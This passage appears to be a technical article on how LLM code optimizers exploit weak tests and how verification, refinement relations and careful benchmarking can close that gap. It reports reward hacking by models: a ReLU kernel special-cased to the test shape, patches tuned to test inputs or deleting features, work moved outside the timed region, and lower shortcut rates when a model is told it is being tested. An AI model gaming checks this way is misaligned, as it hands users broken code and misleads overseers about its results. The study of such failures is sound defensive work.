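# Using software verification to specify goals for autonomous code optimizers

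## How an optimizer exploits the gap between tests and intended behavior

Program optimization means rewriting a program so that it runs faster and still does the same job. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, have done this for decades by applying fixed rules. Large language models now do it too, with far more freedom to replace an algorithm, a data layout or a whole program. An autonomous code optimizer runs such a model in a loop. The model proposes a changed version, and the system checks and times it. The system keeps the version if it passes the checks and is faster than the current best, then asks the model for another.

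Most of these systems check a rewrite by running it on a limited number of inputs. A program can give correct answers on those inputs and wrong answers on others, and optimizing for speed often produces such programs.

### Programs, tests and oracles

An optimizer is any AI system or search procedure that works in this loop. It starts from a *reference program*, the existing program whose behavior every rewrite must preserve. Each rewrite it proposes is a *candidate* until the checks accept it. For example, neural networks apply a function called ReLU to large arrays of numbers. ReLU(x) is max(x, 0), so negative numbers become zero and all others stay the same. The reference program computes ReLU, and a candidate is different code that may compute it faster.

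A test runs a candidate on an input and uses an *oracle* to decide whether the output is right. A person can serve as the oracle by writing down expected answers, such as 0 for the input −2 and 3 for the input 3. If a reference program exists, it is easier to run both programs on the same input and compare their outputs. Comparisons of decimal numbers must allow small differences, because computers round, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A common rule accepts an output *a* against a reference output *b* if |*a* − *b*| ≤ α + ρ|*b*|, where α and ρ are small tolerances such as 0.01. A *test suite* is a collection of tests, and a candidate passes the suite if it passes every test.

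The *intended behavior* is what the people who set the task want the program to do, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The *specification* is the written or executable statement of what a candidate program must do to be accepted. If acceptance depends only on a test suite, the test suite is the specification, and a documented guarantee that no test checks has no effect on acceptance.

*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai et al., 2026) cites Edsger Dijkstra's remark that tests can show the presence of errors but not their absence. A programmer writing code by hand aims for the intended behavior, so the mistakes have no particular relation to the tests, and a reasonable sample of inputs catches many of them. An optimizer's mistakes do depend on the tests, because it selects code that passes them and so keeps the mistakes they miss.

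### Accepted programs and intended programs

Suppose:

1. *r* is the reference program and *T* is a finite set of test inputs.
2. *A* is the set of programs that the checks accept, here every program whose output agrees with *r*(*x*), within tolerance, for each *x* in *T*.
3. *I* is the set of programs that have the intended behavior on every valid input.
4. *t*(*p*) is the running time of a program *p* on some fixed workload.

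The optimizer tries to minimize *t*(*p*) over *A*, but the people who set the task want it minimized over *I*. The *specification gap*, *A* \ *I*, is the set of programs that the checks accept although they lack the intended behavior.

If the tests are sound, every program in *I* passes them, so *I* lies inside *A*. The minimum over the larger set can only be lower or equal:

min over *A* of *t*(*p*) ≤ min over *I* of *t*(*p*).

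The optimizer usually gains by leaving *I*, though that inequality alone does not show this. Some of the work a program in *I* does may affect the output only for valid inputs outside *T*. Deleting that work leaves the test outputs unchanged, so the shortened program belongs to *A*, but it gives a wrong answer on some valid input, so it does not belong to *I*. If the fastest program in *I* contains such work and deleting it saves time on the workload, the fastest program in *A* must lie in the gap. At the extreme, a program can store the answers to the tested inputs and compute nothing.

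The argument shows that optimization favors programs that skip untested work, but how often real optimizers produce them is an empirical question. Some untested work takes almost no time, such as a check for malformed input that the timed workload never triggers, so deleting it gains little. An optimizer also has finite skill and may never come near the fastest member of *A*.

Ye and colleagues state the same objective with a stricter constraint. They require a proof that the old and new functions agree on every input, because tests "establish correctness only on the inputs they contain". The failures they collect include one from Jitskit, a project that synthesizes software systems for a stated workload. An apparent sixfold improvement there came from a system that regenerated the test values instead of storing them.

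Machine-learning researchers call exploiting this gap *reward hacking*. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term for models that settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward during training. Reward hacking can also happen without training, when a search keeps the candidates that score well.

### A ReLU kernel that does nothing

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs in parallel on a graphics processor. AI optimizers often target kernels because they account for much of a neural network's running time. KernelBench is a widely used benchmark for writing kernels. Each of its 250 problems provides a reference program in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and the optimizer must write a faster replacement.

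Problem 19 is ReLU. Its input is an array of 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, about 1.6 billion numbers, which the input generator fills with random values from the interval [0, 1). Because ReLU(x) equals x for x ≥ 0, ReLU is the identity function on every input the generator can produce.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ReLU kernel written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The kernel checks whether the input's shape is 4,096 by 393,216. If it is, the kernel returns the input unchanged; otherwise, it calls a working ReLU kernel. It passed the standard checks with a reported 374-fold speedup, the highest in the benchmark.

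More tests of the same sort would not have exposed the shortcut. A thousand more arrays from [0, 1) all give the right answer, and the working kernel handles arrays of other shapes. Multiplying the test array by −1 reveals the shortcut, with errors as large as 1.0.

Zhang and colleagues read the guard on the shape as deliberate because it matches the test configuration exactly. More charitably, the model may have treated the input generator in its prompt as a statement of which inputs matter. Under either reading, the kernel is in *A* and outside *I*, and a network that passes it negative numbers in an array of the guarded shape gets negative numbers back.

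### How much of the reported speed survives

The ReLU kernel is only one case out of 250 problems. To find out how much such cases matter overall, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, reran the benchmark under stricter conditions and published the results in July 2026. They tested seven models: GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Each model wrote five kernels per problem without feedback, and only the fastest accepted kernel counted. The benchmark has three levels: 100 single operations, 100 chains of operations and 50 complete network architectures. The researchers dropped three of the chains, whose reference programs output zero for every input.

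They made two changes. First, to count as correct, a kernel now had to agree with the reference on four input distributions. The model had seen the original distribution in its prompt, but not the other three, which were the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01, and −1. Multiplying by 3 exposes overflow and accumulated rounding error, multiplying by 0.01 exposes problems near zero, and changing the sign exposes shortcuts like the one for ReLU.

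The other change was to the speed baseline. By default, KernelBench timed PyTorch in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Recent Nvidia processors have a faster mode for matrix multiplication, TF32, which keeps fewer digits and can be turned on in PyTorch with one line of code. A kernel looked much faster than the baseline just by using TF32, so Zhang and colleagues turned it on for PyTorch as well.

Under the original protocol, GPT-5.5 was the best of the seven models, with an average speedup of 1.43. Its average fell to 0.88 under the stricter protocol, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch overall. No model averaged above 1 at any level under the stricter protocol.

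Most of the fall from 1.43 to 0.88 comes from the fairer baseline, so it should not be read as a measure of cheating. On chains of operations, the baseline alone lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85. The hidden tests mattered more on single operations, where they lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the baseline lowered it to 0.90. Only the baseline made a difference on 21.2% of the 250 problems, meaning that it cut at least one model's speedup by half or more. Only the hidden tests made a difference on 11.6%, by rejecting at least one model's kernel that the standard tests had accepted. Both mattered on 2.4%, and neither did on the remaining 64.8%. Of the 29 problems that only the hidden tests affected, 26 were single operations, where a shortcut is easiest to find.

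The average speedups are geometric means, in which a doubling and a halving cancel out. Even in a geometric mean over 100 problems, one kernel with a 374-fold speedup raises the result by about 6% compared with a kernel that only matches PyTorch, so a single shortcut can look like a modest general improvement. After the hidden tests, GPT-5.5 still had at least one passing kernel for 99% of the single-operation problems. Correct kernels were nearly always among its five attempts, but choosing the fastest accepted kernel sometimes meant passing over a correct one.

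The hidden tests also rejected kernels that nobody would call cheating. GPT-5.5 wrote one for group normalization, an operation that rescales groups of numbers by their mean and variance. It computed the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This well-known formula is fast because it needs only one pass over the data, but it has a well-known weakness. It can subtract two nearly equal numbers and leave mostly rounding error. On the standard inputs the error stayed below 0.0001, so those tests rewarded the kernel's speed without exposing the weakness. On inputs three times as large, the error reached 0.236.

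Tests that use four fixed distributions can still miss shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the code of the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after both corrections. Both models flagged the same six kernels, and a manual check confirmed that four used real shortcuts. The researchers removed these shortcuts by requesting new kernels without showing the test inputs in the prompt. They also concede that an optimizer could anticipate their four transformations, or could adjust its outputs to pass the hidden tests if it learned which ones it had failed.

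### Whole codebases, and thousands of accepted kernels

Kernels are small, and KernelBench tested them on an unusually narrow range of inputs. The GSO (General Software Optimization) benchmark uses real codebases. A model must write a patch that keeps the program correct and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. Shetty and Jain (2025) added a detector to GSO. It gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a rubric, has it judge each case several times, and uses the majority verdict.

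By that measure, on average 30% of a model's attempts were reward hacks, and 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests, so the tests caught about two in five hacks. For OpenAI's o3, up to 30% of attempts were hacks that passed the tests. Some patches stored the results of earlier calls or were tailored to the test inputs, and others deleted features of the program.

These figures describe models from 2025 and depend on another model's judgment, though Shetty and Jain tuned the detector by checking hundreds of flagged cases by hand. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable, and avoids them by planting exploits in the tasks and having a program detect their use. In GSO, the hack rate fell when Shetty and Jain raised the speed that a patch had to reach, which is hard to square with the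 formal picture. Most of the hacks were crude and slower than the expert's honest work. The fastest members of *A* may well lie in the gap, but these models were not finding them.

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) reports a larger audit of 2,638 machine-written kernels from the public collection Dr. Kernel, all of which the collection's own pipeline had accepted. Under stricter checks, 1,043 of them (39.5%) failed regardless of the tolerance chosen.

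Of the 1,043 failures, 868 involve special values, which are NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0) and positive and negative infinity. The checks scattered these values through the input and required the output to have them in the same places as the reference. Many kernels returned an ordinary number instead. For example, a ReLU kernel that returns x if x > 0, and 0 otherwise, turns NaN into 0 because NaN > 0 is false, whereas PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN. Without the special-value check, the failure rate falls from 39.5% to 8.7%.

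Shah and Shrestha argue that losing a NaN is a failure, because each kernel is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for a particular PyTorch module, and because a NaN that disappears during training turns a visible error into silent data corruption. Someone whose inputs never contain a NaN could reasonably disagree. The tests cannot settle the question because none of their inputs contain a NaN.

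The other weakness is the definition of acceptance. The collection has no column that records correctness, so Shah and Shrestha counted a kernel as accepted if the pipeline had recorded a speedup for it. They then ran their own copy of KernelBench's standard check on the same kernels, and 2,472 passed. Of those, 958 failed a check without tolerances, which is again 39%, so the loose definition of acceptance does not explain the result. In a second collection, Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer archive, the comparable failure rate was lower, at 20.2% of 213 kernels. Most of those failures occurred because kernels broke on inputs of a different shape.

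The audit is good evidence that *A* is much larger than *I*, but weaker evidence that optimizers seek out the difference, because forgetting to handle NaN is an ordinary oversight. In some kernels, though, the defect itself produces the speedup. One matrix multiplication ran 4.04 times as fast as its reference by returning the same piece of memory on every call, so a second call overwrites the result of the first.

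### The same lesson from program repair

Researchers encountered this problem before language models wrote code, when they built systems to fix bugs without a programmer. GenProg, the best-known early system for automated program repair, searched for a fix by deleting, copying and swapping statements in a faulty program until a variant passed the whole test suite, including a test that exposed the bug. In 2012 its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs in real programs.

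Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard re-examined GenProg's patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They judged that GenProg had correctly repaired 2 of the 105 bugs. Most of the patches amounted to deleting the feature that misbehaved, and no test checked that the feature was still there. They then built Kali, a repair system that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

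GenProg had no speed objective, so deletion succeeded only because it is an easy edit and weak tests can still pass afterward. An optimizer's speed objective also rewards deletion directly, since code that does not run takes no time.

Qi and colleagues also found that most of the reported patches did not produce correct outputs even on the inputs in the test suite. The inputs were adequate, but the scripts that served as the oracle had errors that let these patches pass. Some checked only whether the program had exited normally and ignored what it printed.

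### Wrong results, misleading timings and interference

Reports of reward hacking in code optimization often run together failures that need different remedies.

The sets *A* and *I* describe *wrong results on untested inputs*. The ReLU shortcut, the unstable variance formula and the lost NaN are all failures of this kind. Better test inputs, a better oracle or a proof can reduce such failures, and they are the kind that software verification addresses.

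*Misleading speed measurement* can occur even when a program is correct, as with the slow PyTorch baseline. Three KernelBench problems also have outputs that are always zero. A program that returns zeros for them is correct for every input, so verification would rightly accept it, but it shows a speedup of 30 to 200 times. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from Stanford Scaling Intelligence, the laboratory behind the benchmark, lists timers that stop before the work has finished and problems so small that launching a kernel takes far longer than running it.

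The same update recommends comparing each claimed time with what the hardware can physically do. A correct ReLU kernel must read 1.6 billion four-byte numbers and write as many back, which moves about 12.9 gigabytes. The H200 processor that Zhang and colleagues used moves at most 4.8 terabytes per second, so the job takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. A genuine 374-fold speedup would therefore require PyTorch to take at least a second, but the Stanford laboratory puts its enlarged ReLU problem at about 7 milliseconds on an older processor. A speed check can thus expose a wrong result when a kernel skips enough work to beat the physical limit, but a kernel that skips only a tenth of the work stays within the limit and passes.

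*Interference with the checker* occurs when an optimizer changes or bypasses the mechanism that produces the verdict. The remedy is to isolate that mechanism from the optimizer.

Even a proof of correct behavior does not cover timing, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge of their own proofs. Fixing exploits one at a time has also worked poorly. Stanford Scaling Intelligence reports that new ones appear after each fix and are often harder to detect, and it advises people to read the code of any kernel with a high score.

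### Newer models cheat less

In December 2026, several news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched that month. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

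The spread is too wide to be noise, and it suggests that developers can train much of this behavior away. The results differ from those in July, when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The tasks also differ, so the two sets of results do not show a trend.

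They also differ from code optimization. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counts as cheating tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. A low cheating rate on such tasks is some evidence of a model's general conduct, but weaker evidence of how it behaves when a loop rewards it for every microsecond saved.

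Evidence suggests that an agent's setting strongly affects whether it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six frontier models, with 20,111 agents in all. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any work by others. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. A test-based optimizer follows the same acceptance rule, and if it shows its model earlier accepted candidates, it also shows the model any cheats among them. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% of agents still cheated.

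A low measured rate of shortcut-taking may partly depend on the test conditions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into a shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. Adding one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark lowered the rate to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. On a separate task, speeding up a graph-matching program with a weak grader, Fable 5.2 moved work outside the part that the grader timed and tuned its code to the evaluation inputs. One author did this work in a few days and calls it very tentative, but the second task is close to the usual work of an autonomous code optimizer.

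Even if the low cheating rates are accurate and carry over to optimization, the specification gap stays the same size, because *A* depends on the checks and not on the model's character. Selection for speed also favors any remaining shortcuts, and this effect grows as the search runs longer. Cheating rates also exclude honest mistakes. A model that never cheats can still write the one-pass variance formula or the ReLU that turns NaN into 0, and tests that draw their inputs from [0, 1) will accept both.

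## Stating what must be preserved and what counts as faster

Checking an optimized program more strictly than a test suite does requires first deciding what the program must preserve. It could be required to match the original on every input, only on inputs that callers supply, only where the original's behavior was defined, or only up to rounding. Each requirement allows a different set of programs, and so different ways to gain speed. "Faster" also needs a definition, because an optimizer can exploit a loose measure of speed just as it can exploit a loose test.

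### Four relations between the old program and the new

Let *r* be the reference program and *c* a candidate. The strictest relation is *equality on all inputs*:

*c*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) for every input *x*.

*Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates optimization with a rewrite that seems to preserve a program's results but can change them. The slow program adds the numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop, and the fast one computes *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Both store *n* as a C++ `int`, which on most machines has 32 bits and holds values up to 2,147,483,647. For *n* = 50,000, the sum is 1,250,025,000, which fits, but the fast program first multiplies 50,000 by 50,001, and that product does not fit. The programs can also disagree on negative numbers. For *n* = −3, the loop never runs, so the slow program gives 0, while the fast one gives 3.

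*Equality on a stated input domain* requires agreement only where some condition *P* holds:

if *P*(*x*), then *c*(*x*) = *r*(*x*).

The formula satisfies this relation if *P* is "*n* lies between 0 and 46,340", because the product then does not overflow. For ReLU, *P* could be "no number in the array is negative", and a program that returns its input unchanged would then satisfy the relation. The candidate may do anything on inputs outside the domain, so the relation is safe to use only if callers stay inside it.

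A guard removes the need for that promise. Suppose *g* is a fast program that is correct whenever *P* holds, and define

*h*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) if *P*(*x*), and *h*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) otherwise.

If *P*(*x*) holds, then *h*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) = *r*(*x*). If it does not, *h*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) by definition, so *h* equals *r* on every input. Ye and colleagues propose this construction for specializing a program to a declared kind of input without weakening its correctness.

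*h* must evaluate *P* on every call, which adds overhead. The sum needs only two comparisons, but ReLU requires reading the whole array, which is half the memory traffic of ReLU itself. A guarded shortcut could therefore run about twice as fast as ReLU on arrays without negative numbers and take up to about 50% longer on other arrays. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel had the same structure but checked the wrong condition, the array's shape.

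*Refinement* suits languages that leave some results open. Write *B*(*p*, *x*) for the set of outcomes that the language permits when program *p* runs on input *x*. Refinement requires

*B*(*c*, *x*) ⊆ *B*(*r*, *x*) for every input *x*.

If the language permits only one outcome for *r*, the candidate must produce it. If it permits several, for example because two function arguments may be evaluated in either order, the candidate may produce any one of them. If the behavior of *r* is undefined on *x*, the candidate may produce any outcome on that input.

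Overflow of an ordinary `int` is undefined in C++. If the loop keeps its total in an `int`, the total overflows from *n* = 65,536 onward, and any answer is allowed under refinement for those inputs. The formula is still not a valid refinement, because its product overflows for *n* between 46,341 and 65,535, where the loop still returns the correct total. Computing the product in 64 bits fixes this for all *n* ≥ 0.

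Refinement, unlike equality, works in only one direction, so the new program may be more definite than the old one but never less. *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023) describes how CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, applies this rule. The new program's steps must match the old program's only until the old program reaches undefined behavior.

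*Agreement within a tolerance* takes the rule for comparing test outputs and applies it to every input:

|*c*(*x*) − *r*(*x*)| ≤ α + ρ|*r*(*x*)| for every input *x*.

### Why a tolerance is hard to choose

Reordering a calculation can change much more than its last digits. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 significant binary digits. Near 100,000,000 it can represent only every eighth whole number. In float32,

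(100000000 + 1) − 100000000 = 0, but

(100000000 − 100000000) + 1 = 1.

In the first line, 100000001 rounds back to 100000000, so the 1 disappears. The reordering is provably correct for exact real numbers but not for float32. GPU kernels reorder sums constantly because many threads each add up part of the data.

Suppose the reference program computes the first line and a candidate computes the second. The candidate's answer is exact, but it fails both an equality check and a tolerance check with α = ρ = 0.01, because the reference output is 0 and the difference of 1 exceeds 0.01. A tolerance that scales with the numbers being summed, rather than with the result, would accept the candidate, since a difference of 1 is tiny next to 100 million.

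The same tolerance is too loose elsewhere. With α = 0.01, a program that returns its input unchanged passes as ReLU on any array whose negative numbers all lie between −0.01 and 0. Ye and colleagues warn that a loose relation lets a rewrite drop behavior that callers rely on, and they recommend deriving the relation from what callers observe.

Small errors can also accumulate over a search. If the output of one accepted rewrite is within 0.01 of the original program's, and the output of the next is within 0.01 of that rewrite's, the second may be off by 0.02. After a hundred rewrites, the error could reach 1. Comparing every candidate with the original program, rather than with the current best, prevents this.

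### The existing program as the specification

All four relations compare the candidate with *r*, so they use the existing program as the specification. The main argument for this is that a separate specification is difficult to write. Its writer may leave out part of the intended behavior, and a candidate can then drop that part and still pass. Ye and colleagues point out that even hand-curated specifications contain errors. A reference program already gives an output for every input. People can run it and read it, and they can keep it simple because it does not have to be fast. It also stays fixed while the optimizer tries different algorithms.

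The most obvious weakness of using a reference implementation as the specification is that the reference may be wrong. If a ReLU reference turns NaN into 0, any candidate that corrects this mistake will be rejected for not matching the reference.

Requiring equality with a reference also fixes details that nobody chose. For example, a function may list the files in a folder in whatever order the disk stores them, and an optimized version must then return the same order. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) encountered a similar problem in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, when they had AI agents write new optimization rules for LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. One of LLVM's tests used a program that adds eight copies of a single bit in one-bit arithmetic, where the answer is always 0. The agents' rule replaced the calculation with the constant 0, but the test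 failed because it expected the longer instruction sequence that a human developer's rule had produced. LLVM has since merged a change from Xu and colleagues that addresses the problem.

Callers may depend on an accidental detail, though, so the decision to drop one belongs to people who know the callers.

A new feature has no existing implementation to use as a reference. Someone can write a slow, simple version first and then optimize it, but only a person can judge whether that version does what was intended. When the task is only to optimize existing code, that code is usually a better reference than a new specification, because its bugs are already in use, while an omission from the specification lets the optimizer introduce new ones.

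### What counts as behavior

Besides returning a value, real programs report errors, write files, send messages, use memory and take time. The notation *r*(*x*) suggests only the return value. A relation must cover every effect that the optimizer has to preserve.

The ReLU shortcut differs from PyTorch's ordinary ReLU even on arrays without negative numbers. PyTorch returns a new array, while the shortcut returns the input array itself. If the caller later overwrites the shortcut's output, the input changes too. Comparing the outputs of the two functions would not reveal this difference.

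For command-line programs, Ye and colleagues compared exit status, exact output bytes, file changes, and whether the program timed out. They required exact matches wherever the output was stable. Their proofs leave out effects such as network access. To include these, they suggest describing each program as a function from the responses it receives to the requests it sends, and requiring those functions to be equal. In programs with several threads, the order of events can vary from run to run, so the relation between the original and optimized programs has to specify which orders callers can observe.

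An optimizer should usually reduce memory use and running time, but sometimes they are part of the behavior it must preserve. A password check that stops at the first wrong character takes longer when more of the guess is right, so an attacker who times it can find the password one character at a time. Cryptographic programmers avoid this with constant-time code, whose running time does not depend on the secret. Stopping early is an obvious optimization that leaves every return value unchanged. Compilers have broken constant-time code, according to a study cited in *CISB-Bench* (2026), a dataset of security bugs that compilers introduced.

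### How C compilers lawfully delete safety checks

C compilers have long applied refinement, and what it permits has often surprised programmers. *Security Implications Of Compiler Optimizations On Cryptography* (2019) describes three categories of behavior in the C standard. For *unspecified behavior*, the compiler may choose among two or more possibilities. For *implementation-defined behavior*, such as the size of types, the compiler's makers must also document the choice. For *undefined behavior*, the standard "imposes no requirements".

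Some behavior is undefined partly because processors differ. Shifting the 32-bit number 1 left by 32 places gives 0 on ARM processors and 1 on x86 (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, 2013). Requiring the same answer everywhere would take extra instructions on some machines. Other errors, such as reading outside an array, would take a lot of computation to detect.

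Compiler writers built optimizations on the assumption that undefined behavior never happens. For example, programmers used the test `x + 100 < x`, where *x* is an `int`, to catch overflow, because on most processors a very large *x* plus 100 wraps around to a negative number. But overflow of an `int` is undefined behavior, so the compiler may assume the test is always false and delete it, along with the code that handles the overflow.

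In January 2007, a programmer reported as a bug that GCC, the GNU compiler, had removed an assertion meant to prevent integer overflow (felix-gcc, 2007, *assert(int+100 > int) optimized away*). A GCC developer, pinskia (2007), replied that the code was broken under the language standard, so GCC had no bug. felix-gcc then timed a C++ test program to measure what the optimization gained. The program took 69,859 cycles with the optimization and 69,606 with `-fwrapv`, an option that makes overflow wrap around. Another developer, ian (2007), later added that undefined behavior lets a compiler do anything.

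A case in the Linux kernel had worse consequences. A function in a network driver read a field through a pointer called `tun` and only afterward checked whether the pointer was null. Reading through a null pointer is undefined behavior, so GCC treated `tun` as non-null from the read onward and removed the check.

Normally the read would have crashed on a null pointer. In July 2009 Brad Spengler published an exploit that avoided the crash by placing data at memory address zero. With the check gone, the function went on to use the attacker's data, and the attacker could take over the machine. Zdrnja (2009), in *A new fascinating Linux kernel vulnerability*, wrote that almost anyone auditing the source code would have missed the vulnerability.

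People disagreed about who was at fault. Zdrnja wrote that the compiler introduced a vulnerability that the source code did not contain, and a reader replied that the code was faulty with or without optimization. Sundaram's *Linux "NULL pointer dereferece" in the News* (2009) reports that the kernel developers called it a kernel bug and the compiler developers agreed that it was not theirs. A reader commenting on LWN's *Fun with NULL pointers, part 2* (2009) blamed both the programmer, for using the pointer before checking it, and GCC, for dropping the check without a warning. The fix addressed both complaints. A patch moved the read below the check, and Linux 2.6.30.2 also turned on a compiler option that keeps such checks, according to Arch Linux's *CVE-2009-1987 null pointer dereference vulnerability in tun_chr_poll()* (2009).

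GCC's output was acceptable under the C standard, but it was not what the people who wrote the check wanted. The compiled driver was therefore in the specification gap, with the standard as the specification.

Compiler writers defend these optimizations as a source of speed, but the overall gains were minimal across the 24 applications timed in *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization* (Popescu and Lopes, 2025). Popescu and Lopes modified LLVM so that they could switch off 18 kinds of reasoning from undefined behavior, and ran the applications on Intel, AMD and ARM processors. One JSON parser ran 13% slower when they disabled either of two kinds, but it recovered the loss when the compiler could optimize across source files. They also report that some loops run up to 40% faster on some processors when the compiler can rule out overflow of the loop counter. Even so,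 a stricter relation would have slowed most of the applications only slightly.

### Finding the checks that a compiler may delete

Wang and colleagues built a tool, STACK, to find code that programmers expect to run but compilers may discard. They call such code *unstable* and define it as code that a compiler may change under standard C but not under an imaginary dialect in which overflow wraps around and address zero is an ordinary address.

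STACK applies this idea with a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. For each piece of code, it first uses the solver to look for an input that reaches the code. If none exists, the code is dead, and STACK ignores it. If one exists, STACK searches again with the added condition that nothing undefined has happened on the way. If no input satisfies both conditions, the code is unstable. In the Linux driver, the program reaches the error return only if `tun` is null, and the earlier read is defined only if `tun` is not null. No value satisfies both, so STACK reports the check. Similarly, it tests whether the added condition lets it replace an expression with something simpler, such as "false".

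Developers confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs that STACK had found in systems including the Linux kernel, the Postgres database and the Python interpreter. Wang and colleagues also ran it on the 8,575 Debian Linux packages with C or C++ code, and it reported unstable code in 3,471 of them (about 40%). The Debian reports were not confirmed as bugs, but false alarms were rare in the systems where the researchers examined every report. All 11 reports for the Kerberos authentication system were real, and 4 of the 68 for Postgres concerned harmless redundant checks.

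STACK also misses cases. It analyzes one function at a time, after merging some functions into their callers, and it does not model every kind of undefined behavior. It found seven of ten known examples from real systems.

Another 26 of the Postgres reports were what Wang and colleagues call *time bombs*, checks that the standard allowed compilers to delete but that no compiler in their survey had deleted yet. They had tried six typical checks on 12 compilers. GCC's 2001 version deleted one of the six, and its 2013 version deleted five. The standard had allowed these deletions all along, but the newer version was better at making them. Likewise, a loose relation that causes no trouble when an autonomous optimizer uses one model may cause trouble when it uses a stronger one.

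AI agents also make plain mistakes about undefined behavior. Xu and colleagues gave four models 19 tasks from LLVM's recent history and used a proof tool to check whether programs rewritten by the agents' rules refined the originals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no incorrect transformations, while Gemini 3 Flash produced them in 4 tasks, GPT-5.4 in 5 and GPT-5.4 mini in 7. Some rules relied on a guarantee without checking for it. For example, LLVM can mark a comparison as having two operands of the same sign, which lets a signed comparison replace an unsigned one. Without the mark, the replacement can be wrong because −1 is less than 1 in a signed comparison but not in an unsigned one, which treats −1 as a huge number.

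Anyone who uses refinement to decide whether to accept a rewrite of C code must therefore say which version of C the refinement relation uses. The C standard allows an optimizer to delete an overflow check from the source code, but a dialect with wraparound, like the one Wang and colleagues imagined, would not. Compiler options such as `-fwrapv` provide part of that dialect, but GCC's options did not cover every kind of undefined behavior when Wang and colleagues examined them.

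### What counts as faster

Once the relation is fixed, the optimizer minimizes *t*(*c*), the running time of *c* on some workload. The choice of workload can determine which program is faster. For example, the guarded ReLU shortcut is faster than ordinary ReLU on arrays without negative numbers but can be slower on other arrays, although both programs are correct on all inputs.

Ye and colleagues distinguish among hiding the workload from the optimizer, showing the optimizer a sample of the workload, and describing the workload in general terms. Showing inputs is dangerous if tests decide acceptance, because the optimizer can store the answers for those inputs. If acceptance requires a proof that covers every input, a sample can affect only which inputs run fast.

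A workload that exercises one function may also be a poor measure of the whole program's speed. If a function takes a share *s* of the total time and becomes *k* times as fast, the program speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*). For example, if a function takes a fifth of the time, making it ten times as fast speeds up the program by only 22%.

The baseline needs the same care. KernelBench's reported speedups fell sharply once the PyTorch baseline could also use TF32. Shypula and colleagues compiled every program with aggressive compiler optimizations turned on, so their speedups count only improvements beyond those the compiler made. A speedup over a slow reference can also mislead. The applications that Ye and colleagues optimized in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, became 12% faster but still ran at about 15% of the speed of the C, C++, Go and Rust originals.

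Speed can come at the expense of other resources. A program that stores earlier results may run faster and use far more memory, so the objective should include limits:

minimize *t*(*c*), subject to the chosen relation and *m*(*c*) ≤ *M*,

where *m*(*c*) is the candidate's peak memory use and *M* the most that the task allows. Program size or energy can have limits of the same kind.

When performance has more than one measure, some candidates are neither better nor worse overall. Xu and colleagues estimate two measures for each rewritten program, processor cycles and the number of small internal operations. They call a rewrite profitable if neither number rises and at least one falls, and regressive if neither falls and at least one rises. They allow mixed rewrites, in which one rises and the other falls. Someone with a strict limit on either measure would have to reject some of these.

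Human experts also misjudge which code is faster. On variations of LLVM's own test programs, none of the 19 human-written rules that Xu and colleagues examined changed a program's meaning, but 9 sometimes made programs slower. One rule replaced two instructions with a single comparison. If another part of the program still needed the first instruction's result, that instruction had to stay, so the comparison replaced only the second instruction and was slower than it.

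### Programs that seem faster without changing

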